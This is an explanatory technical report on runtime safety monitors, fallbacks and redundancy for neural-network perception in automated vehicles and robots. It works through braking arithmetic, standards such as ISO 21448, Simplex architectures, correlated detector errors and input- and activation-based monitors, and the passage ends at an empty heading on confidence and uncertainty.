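# Safety monitors and decision functions for learned perception, and the use of explanations as warning signals

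## What are a safety monitor and a decision function, and why does learned perception need them?

A safety monitor is a component that assesses, while a machine is running, whether another component's output can be trusted. A decision function combines this assessment with the output itself to select the machine's next action. Engineers have built such supervisors since around 1990, under names like safety kernel and safety bag, for uses including railway interlockings. They matter more now because many machines depend on learned perception, in which a trained model, usually a neural network, turns sensor data into information about the surroundings, such as the position of a pedestrian. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples, without anyone specifying what a pedestrian looks like.

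*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses automatic emergency braking to show why engineers need learned perception, even though a laser scanner and a simple rule would be far easier to verify. The laser can detect an object ahead, but it can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing down slightly may be enough. A car that stopped for every object would make little progress. Camera pixels contain the missing information, but no one can state a safety rule in terms of raw pixel values. The car therefore needs a neural network to interpret the pixels, and the car's safety then depends on the network's output.

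Testing before release is not enough either. The network has no complete specification to test against, engineers cannot easily trace why it produced a given output, and there are far too many possible images to cover. Ferreira and colleagues add that a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, which is the most difficult of these problems to handle at runtime.

### Silent failure

Consider a car driving at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s. A forward camera delivers ten images, or frames, a second, and a network searches each of them for pedestrians. The brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s². The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 13.9² / (2 × 8), or about 12 m. Between two frames the car covers 1.4 m. (A real car also loses some distance while the computer works and the brake pressure builds up. The example leaves this out.)

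For each frame, the network produces candidate boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the network gives a real pedestrian 0.3, the resulting list is empty, which is also the correct output for an empty road. The program has not crashed, the hardware passes its self-test, and the rest of the car receives no error code. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the term "silent failure" for such outputs, which are confident and wrong and come without any sign of error.

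Confidence scores give limited protection. In many classifiers, they come from softmax, a formula that rescales the network's raw outputs so that they add up to one. When a dog crosses the road, a network trained without a class for dogs will therefore still divide its confidence among the classes it has, even though none of them is correct.

Yang and Wang ran YOLOv4, a widely used detection network, in the driving simulator CARLA. They required it to detect any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios it was 99% reliable. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it broke the requirement 31 times and gave no internal indication of the failure. In one of these silent failures, the car turned a corner into low sun, and a pedestrian who was plainly visible before and after the turn disappeared from the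 output for 12 consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, the example car would cover 16.7 m in that time, which is more than its braking distance.

The figure of 31 is not an estimate of how often failures happen on real roads, because the researchers designed the difficult scenarios to provoke them. Not every failure was a lost pedestrian. In one run, a mailbox briefly hid part of a person, and the confidence dipped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered.

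### Faults, performance limits and the edge of the domain

Functional safety is the established engineering discipline for dangerous electronics. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly. These systems carry out safety functions, which bring the equipment into a safe state or keep it there. Functional safety has traditionally dealt with faults, such as a failing memory chip or a programming mistake, through self-tests, redundant hardware and a strict development process.

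The car may miss the pedestrian even though the chip works and the code does exactly what its programmers wrote. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers deviations from an intended function that is presumed safe. For the remaining hazards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits in performance. A car needs both functional safety and safety of the intended functionality.

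ISO 21448 describes how a fault-free system can cause harm, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies this description to neural networks. A triggering condition (glare) activates a weakness of the network (poor detection in overexposed images), which leads to a deficient output (no bounding box) and then to hazardous behavior by the vehicle (it does not brake). A deficient output need not lead to hazardous behavior. In one of the paper's examples, the network mistakes a stop sign of a design it has never seen for another sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops.

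Using the system outside its operational design domain can also cause harm. This domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) for which its makers have specified it. A car specified for highways may get into trouble on a mountain road even though nothing in it is broken and its network performs as well as ever. ISO treats switching the system on outside the domain as foreseeable misuse, and leaving the domain during a trip as an event that calls for a response by the driver or the system.

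In practice, a performance limit is hard to distinguish from a departure from the domain. Abrecht and colleagues point out that engineers can describe the domain only coarsely, in terms such as weather and road layout, not pixel by pixel. A car can therefore meet every listed condition while its camera delivers an out-of-distribution input, an image unlike those in the training data. The perception model may still process such an image correctly, and it can make errors on familiar ones, so Ferreira and colleagues want monitors judged by whether they catch wrong outputs rather than unusual inputs.

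These distinctions matter because each source of harm needs a different check. A self-test can reveal a broken camera, and comparing the weather, time and map position with the permitted conditions can reveal that the car has left its domain. Neither will reveal a missed pedestrian on a permitted street at noon, so something also has to check the perception output itself.

### One frame, without a monitor and with one

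Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 m ahead in the example car's lane, and low sun has washed out part of the current frame. The network returns an empty list.

Without a monitor, the decision function receives only this list. Its rule is to brake for a pedestrian in the lane and otherwise hold the speed, so it holds the speed, and a tenth of a second later the car is 1.4 m closer. This single miss does no harm, because the car needs 12 m to stop and has 20 m, a margin of 8 m, or five frames. But the next frame shows the same network nearly the same scene under the same sun, so misses tend to come in runs. Six in a row use up the margin. After 12, as in the simulated glare, 3.3 m remain, and even with full braking the car would hit the pedestrian at about 43 km/h.

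With a monitor, a second function examines the same frame and computes an alarm score, a single number that it compares with a threshold. The score might rise with the share of overexposed pixels, or because a pedestrian who was present in earlier frames has vanished without leaving the lane. Here the score crosses the threshold, so the decision function receives an alarm along with the empty list. The alarm doesn't show that a pedestrian is there, but it means the empty list is no longer a reason to treat the road as clear. The decision function switches to its fallback, a simpler behaviour or component that takes over when the perception output can no longer be trusted. In this case the fallback is to brake, and the car stops 8 m short of the pedestrian. If the alarm had come three frames later, the car would have stopped just under 4 m short. An alarm six frames late would not have prevented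 the collision.

A fallback should lead to a safe state, a condition of the whole system in which the risk is acceptable. ISO uses a related term, minimal risk condition, for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip. For many machines the safe state is "off", but a stopped car is in a safe state only if it stands somewhere suitable, such as the roadside rather than the middle lane of a motorway. Ferreira and colleagues warn that both usual fallbacks can be dangerous: emergency braking on a highway, and handing control back to a human when the situation demands a fast reaction. Engineers therefore have to treat the choice of action as a separate problem, along with how to connect the parts.

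### What an alarm costs

A monitor can miss a failure, by raising no alarm when there is a perception error, or raise a false alarm about an output that was good enough. Whether an output is good enough depends on the task. For example, mistaking a tree for a street lamp is a perception error, but it may not change what the car does.

A monitor that raises an alarm on every frame never misses a failure, but it reduces availability to zero. Availability is the share of operating time in which the system performs its task and is not in fallback. A monitor that never raises an alarm misses every failure. Every useful monitor lies between these extremes, and moving its threshold usually trades missed failures against false alarms.

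The frame rate makes this trade-off harder, because at ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Researchers often report how many failures a monitor catches when its threshold is set to accept 95% of valid inputs, one of the measures that Ferreira and colleagues list. At that threshold, the example car's monitor would raise up to 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds, and the car would brake needlessly if it reacted to each one. Even one false alarm per thousand frames would mean 36 an hour. An engineer can require the alarm to persist for several frames before the car reacts, but the car travels another 1.4 m during each frame of waiting. Needless braking is also a hazard, as in an example from ISO where an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

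The monitor that Yang and Wang built checked in every frame whether the detector still met the requirement on confidence and consistency. It caught 29 of the 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios. In the two failures it missed, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and no rule covered that case. The catch rate somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because the researchers defined failure by the same requirement that the monitor checks. Zero false alarms in 100 short drives is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100, which would be a nuisance in daily use.

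US regulators are currently investigating missed failures in Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD. FSD perceives the road with cameras alone, and Tesla added software to detect when poor visibility degrades them. This software is a monitor, and its fallback is the human driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA has reached no final finding. In July it sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including how much time passes between the appearance of an obstruction, its recognition, the alert and the disengagement. A driver who needs a second and a half to react travels 21 m at 50 km/h before braking, so a correct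 alarm one second before a crash is in practice a missed failure.

### Explanations as a possible warning signal

An explanation of a network describes the factors that influenced its output in a form that people can understand. It may be a saliency map, which is a grid of numbers, laid out like the image, that shows how much each region contributed. It may also name concepts, such as "legs" or "wheel", or give reasons in a sentence. Developers use explanations to find out why a network misbehaves, and investigators use them after an accident. In both cases, a person has time to study the explanation.

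One can also compute the explanation while the car is driving, condense it into a number, called an explanation signal, and pass this signal to the monitor. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian with high confidence, but the saliency map shows that a shadow on the asphalt produced the result. The box and the score look normal, so only the explanation reveals the error.

There are also reasons to doubt explanations as warning signals. An explanation can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete, as the Bureau of Indian Standards document cautions, and insight into some layers of a network does not justify confidence in the others. A more basic difficulty is that when a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so there is no output whose causes a saliency map could show in the ordinary way. In Yang and Wang's design, a broken rule rather than an explanation raises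 the alarm, and a saliency map may then help engineers find the cause. They consider pixel-level explanations hard for an operator to act on.

The central question is therefore whether a signal designed to help people understand a model can also warn a machine, within a tenth of a second and without a person watching, that the model's output is wrong. A safety engineer needs more than a signal that tends to rise when the network errs. The signal must also catch failures that a brightness check, a confidence score or a second sensor would miss, without causing more false alarms.

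## How are the perception component, the monitor and the fallback connected?

In the example car, each camera image goes to both the network and the monitor, and the decision function brakes the car if the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can also connect the parts in other ways. Clause 10.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards document, whose international original is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, describes three arrangements: a monitor that switches to a conventional backup, a supervision function that keeps the learned component's output within safe limits, and redundant models whose outputs a voter combines. A machine can use more than one at once.

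### A monitor that switches to a backup

The learned component computes its output from the sensor data. Meanwhile, the monitor checks the component's input, output or internal values and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. A backup function, built without machine learning, can be a simpler controller or a fixed action such as switching off the power. A switch passes on the learned component's output until the monitor raises an alarm, and then passes on the backup's output.

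This arrangement protects against any failure that the monitor detects, whatever went wrong inside the network. However, someone has to design and maintain a second way of doing the job, and performance drops whenever the backup is active. The arrangement fails if the monitor misses the error or raises the alarm too late for the backup to prevent the accident.

Control engineers know this design as the Simplex architecture. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1994 proposal by Lui Sha and colleagues, who wanted to test new, complex controllers on dangerous equipment without having to trust them. Simplex combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor only has to determine whether the safe controller could still recover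 from the machine's current state, not whether the high-performance controller is right.

Nesti and colleagues built such a system for a rotary pendulum, a rod that needs constant correction to stay upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network with 769 parameters balanced the rod, and a linear formula served as the safe controller. The researchers estimated the region of states from which the linear formula returns the rod to balance. They described this region with an index, xᵀPx, where x lists the pendulum's two angles and two angular velocities and P is a matrix of fixed numbers. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. When it passes 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller, and the network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. In the test, a strong push drove the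 pendulum towards instability under the network's control, and the safe controller restored balance.

The two controllers ran on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a software layer that divides a computer's processors and memory between several operating systems. The network ran under Linux, while the monitor and the safe controller ran under a small real-time system. Only the real-time system had access to the motor, so a crash or an intruder on the Linux side could not move the pendulum directly. The monitor also checked that the network's outputs were recent, because a late output can be as harmful as a wrong one. In 10,000 samples, the slowest round trip took 3.98 ms, barely within the 4 ms control cycle.

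The safety guarantee also has a gap, because the system switches only after the index has passed 1, when the pendulum is already outside the region where the calculation guarantees recovery. A strict design would predict the next state and switch one step earlier. The researchers left this out to save computing time, arguing that their region was a cautious estimate, and they never saw a failed recovery. Three of the paper's seven authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

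In the doer/checker pattern, which is closely related to Simplex, a complex "doer" proposes an output or action, and a simpler "checker" tests each proposal before it takes effect. If the proposal fails, the system stops or moves to a safe state. The classic Simplex monitor checks the state of the machine, whereas a checker tests the proposal itself. This can simplify the engineering, because testing whether a planned path crosses an obstacle is usually easier than planning a good path.

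Functional-safety standards assign each safety function an integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop it. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020), engineers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety if the monitor is sufficiently independent of it, but they must then develop the monitor to the level originally assigned to the learned component. This is difficult if the monitor is itself a neural network. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards document, engineers may use such a monitor but should justify how independent it is of the model it supervises.

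### A safe envelope

In the second arrangement, every output of the learned component passes through a supervision function. This function computes a permitted range, called a safe envelope, from the same input the learned component receives. It leaves outputs inside the range unchanged and replaces any output outside the range with the nearest permitted value. If a learned speed controller outputs 70 km/h and the upper limit is 50 km/h, the car drives at 50 km/h. Some engineers call this arrangement a safety cage.

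The envelope stops extreme outputs without anyone having to diagnose their cause, but it doesn't stop wrong outputs within the range. For example, driving at 50 km/h is reasonable on an empty street but could kill a pedestrian 10 m ahead.

Tightening the limits helps only up to a point. The Bureau of Indian Standards document warns that simple limits can inhibit the learned component so much that its behaviour mimics the limiter, which removes the benefit of having it. Suppose the example car's supervisor permitted only speeds from which the car's brakes could stop it within 5 m, which means at most 32 km/h. On most streets the network would request a higher speed, the supervisor would reduce it to 32 km/h, and the car would drive as it would with the limiter alone.

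Limits on single commands have another weakness, which is that a machine with momentum does not respond at once. A command to brake is always within the permitted range, but it may come too late. The document therefore points to barrier functions, a method from control theory that places the limit on the state of the machine. For the example car, a simple barrier function is

h = d − v² / (2 × 8),

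where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The value of h is the margin left after full braking, which was 8 m for the pedestrian at 20 m. While the car brakes fully, d and the remaining braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. A supervisor can therefore permit any command while h is comfortably positive and force full braking before it reaches zero. Barrier functions of this kind stop the machine from leaving the safe set but do nothing to bring it back towards the middle. For this reason the document suggests using them as a trigger for a backup controller, which joins the envelope to the switching arrangement.

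Nesti and colleagues combined the two in their other experiment, with a wheeled rover in a laboratory corridor about 20 m long. A neural network set the rover's speed and turning rate from three distances measured by LiDAR, a laser scanner. The supervisor divided the surroundings into zones. It capped the speed at 1.5 m/s if an obstacle was in the outer zone and at 1 m/s if one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the supervisor stopped the rover until a person released it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. When they simulated an attack by doubling the network's output, the caps limited the speed and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

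These runs demonstrate that the mechanism works, but they are too few to give a failure rate. They also provide little evidence of how much the caps reduce performance, because the unmodified network could not request more than 1 m/s and so never reached the caps. Cautious side zones, however, would have stopped the rover repeatedly in the corridor, which was only about 2 m wide, so the researchers made these zones smaller.

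### When perception is the untrusted part

The learned part in both experiments was a controller. The monitor determined the machine's state using sensors the researchers trusted, which were angle encoders on the pendulum and LiDAR on the rover. The rover used its camera only to find a QR code at the end of the course.

A monitor for learned perception has no such trusted information about the world. The barrier function above needs the distance d to the pedestrian, which the network supplies in the example car. If the network returns an empty list, the supervisor has no obstacle to put into the formula, so it permits the present speed and the car hits the pedestrian, even though the calculation is correct. A Simplex monitor has the same problem because it needs the obstacle's position to calculate whether braking will succeed.

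One remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler way of perceiving the scene. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), including Sha, developed such a design in *Perception Simplex* after reviewing fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three of the four cases with public investigation reports, the perception system had failed to detect an obstacle (a truck, a semi-trailer and a crash barrier). In the fourth, it had ignored a pedestrian after its classification of her changed. The researchers therefore wanted a monitor that checks only whether an obstacle is present.

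They argue that this question does not require classification. A vehicle avoids collisions if it stays out of the combined area of all obstacles, so the checker only has to detect which space is occupied. The neural network still classifies objects, because this helps the car predict movements and drive smoothly. The checker intervenes only when the network has missed something that the car could hit before it can stop. This avoids the problem of a laser-guided car that brakes for every object.

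For the checker, Bansal and colleagues chose Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that groups LiDAR points by geometry. It processed a scan of about 170,000 points in 40 ms on a single processor core, which fits within the example car's 100 ms cycle. Because the algorithm follows explicit rules, the researchers could analyse which obstacles it is certain to detect under stated conditions. They illustrate such a guarantee with the inequality y ≥ ax + b, where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the LiDAR. If a is 0.01 and b is zero, an obstacle must be 1 cm tall for every metre of distance, so the algorithm is certain to detect a 10 cm obstacle from 10 m away. The example car can stop within that distance from 45 km/h but not quite from 50 km/h, which gives a speed limit that no one could derive in this way from a neural network's test score.

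The guarantee covers only missed obstacles, and it holds only if its conditions are met, including fresh, complete LiDAR data. A LiDAR checker of this kind cannot detect that the network has misread a red traffic light. The researchers also inserted the faults in simulation, so their results show how the system responds to a missed obstacle but not how often a real network misses one.

A second sensor can disagree with the first. *Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, describes a modified golf cart that measured distances with both a LiDAR and a stereo camera. Two measurements cannot give a majority, so the engineers had to add a third channel or decide in advance which sensor to trust. They chose the LiDAR and used the camera as a checker. That choice does harm when the camera is right and the LiDAR is wrong, and finding out how often this happens takes a detailed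 analysis of how the two sensors fail together. Where no second sensor is available, the monitor has to work from the network's own input, output and internal values.

### Several models and a vote

In the redundant arrangement, the sensor data go to several learned models, each of which produces an output. A voter or aggregator, usually a short piece of conventional code, combines these outputs into one. This protects against errors peculiar to a single model, such as those caused by a gap in its training data. The system needs computing power for every model, and engineers have to train and test each one.

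The voting rule determines which detector errors affect the final decision. Suppose three detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and report a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes, and that all these errors are independent. If the car brakes whenever at least one detector reports a pedestrian, it overlooks one pedestrian in a million but brakes in about 3% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when at least two do, both error rates are about 0.03%. Engineers call these rules one-out-of-three and two-out-of-three, and with more models they can further adjust the balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms.

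A vote can also make things worse, because if two of the three models share a blind spot, they outvote the one that is right. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore distinguish between models that fail at the same time and models that fail in the same way. On a small radio-controlled car, they also tried an arrangement without voting. One network decided whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, then passed the image to a specialist network for steering. This clearly improved on a single model in initial offline tests, but the first network, now the aggregator, was itself a learned component and sometimes chose the wrong specialist.

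Redundancy does not much reduce the safety work needed for each model. Morikawa and Matsubara recommend at least three models, each with its own fault detection, that differ either in design, training data and development team or in the kind of input they use. They know of only one accepted method for lowering the integrity level of the individual models, a procedure in ISO 26262 for splitting a requirement between independent elements. Without it, every model may need the full set of safety measures.

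### Common causes

All three arrangements depend on the parts not failing together. Engineers distinguish cascading failures, in which one part's failure brings down another, from common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several parts at once. A hypervisor helps against cascading failures but not against a common cause, such as a defect in the rover's LiDAR, which supplied data to both the network and the monitor. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

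The standard defence is diversity, which means building redundant parts differently. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) describes a more successful case, the Boeing 777, whose flight computers have channels with different microprocessors and compilers, so that a flaw in one chip or tool does not affect them all. Different chips and compilers would not help two pedestrian detectors in low sun, because the difficulty lies in the image.

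A small calculation shows how much is at stake. Let two detectors each miss a share p of pedestrians. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same pedestrians. With p = 1%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Pedestrians missed by both, per 10,000 | Share of one detector's misses that the other catches |
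|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The familiar figure of 0.01% holds only in the first row. A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a test, doubles that figure. At a correlation of 0.6, the second detector reduces the misses by less than half.

The two detectors' errors can be correlated even if their development teams have never met, because some images are hard for both. Suppose 2% of pedestrians appear against low sun, where each detector misses 40% of them, and each misses only 0.2% of the others. Each detector then misses about 1% of pedestrians overall. Suppose also that in any given light the two detectors err independently of each other. Both then miss 16% of the pedestrians against low sun (0.4 × 0.4), which alone amounts to 32 per 10,000 pedestrians overall. If their errors were independent across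 all pedestrians, both would miss only about one per 10,000.

### How diverse are neural networks?

Bloomfield and colleagues report that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others repeatedly found correlated failures in conventional programs written by separate teams. Diversity helped, but usually far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One explanation is that different programmers make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

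Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the effect for neural networks. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise either handwritten letters or the objects in tiny colour photographs, and varied the training data, the architecture and the random starting values. With the same training data, the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting values made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. Their accuracy on the photographs fell from about 72% to 66%.

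In the same experiment, the researchers also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were, measured by the spread of their softmax outputs. For the most uncertain eighth of the images, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.36. For the most confident eighth, it was close to 1, though this value probably rests on few images because confident errors are rare. Even so, it suggests that a second network may help least with confident errors, the silent failures for which a monitor is most needed.

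Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the networks' errors less correlated by penalising shared errors during training. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks performed worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, although the errors remained far from independent. All these experiments used toy problems and very simple networks, and the researchers caution that the figures do not carry over directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. An engineer who wants to claim independence for real sensors would have to demonstrate it, which the researchers calculate would take roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

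*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) reports a more favourable result. Two networks were each trained on a different half of 60,000 training images. In one variant, they recognised 99.42% and 99.56% of the test images, and their combined output reached 99.57%. Networks trained on all the images reached 99.58%, and the paper treats this near match as a promising sign for diverse training. But the combination beat the better network by only 0.01 percentage points, so it made up for the smaller training sets and added almost no further protection.

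For the example car, a second camera network with a different architecture would therefore be a weak safeguard. Different training data would help somewhat more. The best candidate is a sensor that low sun affects differently, such as LiDAR, combined with an algorithm whose limits engineers can calculate, as in Perception Simplex. But heavy rain or fog could still degrade the camera and the LiDAR together, and engineers would have to measure how often that happens before multiplying the two miss rates.

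## What can a monitor check without explaining the network?

A monitor for the example car's pedestrian detector can check the camera image, the values inside the network or the detector's output. In a car with more sensors, it can also compare the output with data from a LiDAR or a second camera. None of these checks requires an explanation of the network's behaviour, and many need little computing time, so they are the baseline that an explanation signal has to beat.

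In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) classify monitors by whether they read the network's inputs, internal values or outputs. They cover only monitors that engineers can add without changing or retraining the network. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Ferreira and colleagues add other sensors as a fourth place to check, and also cover networks trained to estimate their own reliability. They found the published results too contradictory to say which methods work best. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers.

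### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers designed most of these monitors to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Of the 16 methods in the table by Schotschneider and colleagues, ten target unfamiliar inputs in some form and three target wrong outputs, with one method counted in both groups. Only one of the 16 is meant to detect missed objects, and the network it monitors uses LiDAR data rather than camera images.

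Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can be a poor detector of errors, because a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames are unfamiliar, and the network makes errors on 20 of them and on 18 of the 900 familiar frames. A monitor that flagged all 100 unfamiliar frames and no others would raise 80 alarms about correct outputs and miss 18 of the 38 errors.

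Many monitors nevertheless check for unfamiliar inputs, because a developer can build one from the training data alone. Building a monitor that detects errors directly requires examples of the network's errors, which are rare if the network is good. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes several monitors that detect errors directly, in which a second network learns from the first one's past successes and failures. In one, a robot used its earlier visits to a place to estimate how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and this estimate determined whether it could drive autonomously.

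### The input image

The simplest input checks measure properties such as brightness, blur and noise. They can detect a defective camera or water drops on the lens, but not an unknown kind of object in a well-exposed image.

An autoencoder can detect less obvious differences. It is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from this list. Developers train both halves on ordinary driving images. Because the list is too short to store every pixel, the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in those images, and it tends to reconstruct an image badly if the regularities are absent. The alarm score is the reconstruction error,

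e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where n is the number of pixel values, xᵢ is an original value and x̂ᵢ is the reconstructed one. If 99.9% of ordinary images have an error below 0.02, the developers might choose 0.02 as the threshold, and a frame with an error of 0.035 would then raise an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have used this method in a driving simulator to anticipate a car's misbehaviour when conditions such as the weather changed.

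However, the average hides errors in small regions. A pedestrian who measures 85 by 30 pixels covers about 0.12% of a full-HD image, so even an error ten times the normal level there raises the image's average by only about 1%. Low sun is also a problem because it can leave a uniformly white patch, which contains little detail and may be easy to reconstruct. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so an image that is easy for the autoencoder can still be hard for the detector.

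### Distance to the training data

A monitor can avoid this mismatch by reading the detector's own internal values. A neural network processes an image in layers of units called neurons, each of which produces one number. Early layers contain fine detail, such as edges, while later layers contain features closer to the final interpretation. The monitor compares these numbers for the current image with those from the network's training images.

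A monitor can measure how many standard deviations a neuron's value lies from its average. If the values follow a bell curve, 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) shows why checking each neuron separately isn't enough. Two neurons may normally rise and fall together, so a high value in one with a low value in the other is suspicious even if each value is ordinary on its own.

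The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Here z contains the neurons' values for the current image, μ contains their averages over the training images of one class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each neuron's value varies and how the values vary together. The monitor calculates D for every class and uses the smallest result as its alarm score.

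Suppose two neurons' activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If both activations are 2, their Mahalanobis distance from the average is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If one is 2 and the other is −2, the distance is about 8.9, although each value is only two standard deviations from its average.

The threshold depends on how the values are assumed to be distributed. If they follow a bell curve, 0.3% of a neuron's ordinary values lie more than three standard deviations from the average. The tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality as more cautious because it holds for any distribution. However, the inequality guarantees only that this share is at most one in nine (11%). Engineers must also choose which layer to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best layer varies between datasets and that no one has established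 general guidelines. In the LiDAR study on missed objects, earlier layers gave better detection than the last one.

### Activation patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces each neuron's value to a single bit. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so for any image a neuron is either on (1) or off (0). For example, five neurons might produce the pattern 10110.

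After training the network, the researchers ran the training images through it and stored the pattern of every correctly classified image, separately for each class. When the network later classifies an image as a stop sign, the monitor counts the positions in which the image's pattern differs from each stored stop-sign pattern. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in two positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. The monitor raises an alarm if the new pattern's distance from every stored stop-sign pattern is greater than γ, a number the engineer chooses.

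The researchers tested this on a German traffic-sign dataset, but built the monitor only for stop signs. Of the 84 neurons in the chosen layer, they used the 21 with the most influence on the output. At γ = 3, each stored pattern and its neighbours make up 1,562 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns. To keep the comparison fast, they stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure whose lookup time depends on the number of neurons, not the number of patterns.

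| Differences allowed (γ) | Images that raised an alarm | Share of alarms on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

All these images came from the same source as the training data, and the network misclassified only 3.27% of them. At γ = 3, more than half of the alarms were for misclassified images, so an alarm was strong evidence of an error.

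However, the result probably rests on very few images. The paper gives only percentages, but all eight in the table fit a set of 240 images. The last row would represent 11 alarms, 6 of them correct, and with so few alarms the true share of correct ones could plausibly be from 23% to 83%. The first row would represent 79 alarms, 8 of them correct, so allowing three differences would have missed at least two errors that the strictest setting caught. The researchers also used these validation images to choose γ, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new data.

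Their test on handwritten digits shows more clearly that a monitor misses more errors when it is set to raise fewer alarms. When they allowed two differences instead of none, the share of images that raised an alarm fell from 7.66% to 0.6%, and the share of alarms that were correct rose from 10.70% to 31.66%. The network misclassified 1.19% of the digits. These figures imply that the monitor caught about 69% of the errors when no differences were allowed, but only about 16% when two were.

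Later monitors also compare internal values with a record from training, but they store more information or store it differently. According to the tutorial, a method from 2023 keeps the binary patterns in ordinary arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor. It also covers convolutional layers, which process an image region by region, and it outperformed other detectors of unfamiliar inputs at the time. Box monitors instead record the smallest and largest value of each neuron during training and raise an alarm when a value falls outside this range. A single box can include large empty areas between groups of training images, so newer versions group the images into clusters, each with its own box. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2024 version for object detectors that performed well on two driving datasets and needed little extra computing time. It is still designed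 to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than pedestrians the object detector has missed.

### Confidence and uncertainty

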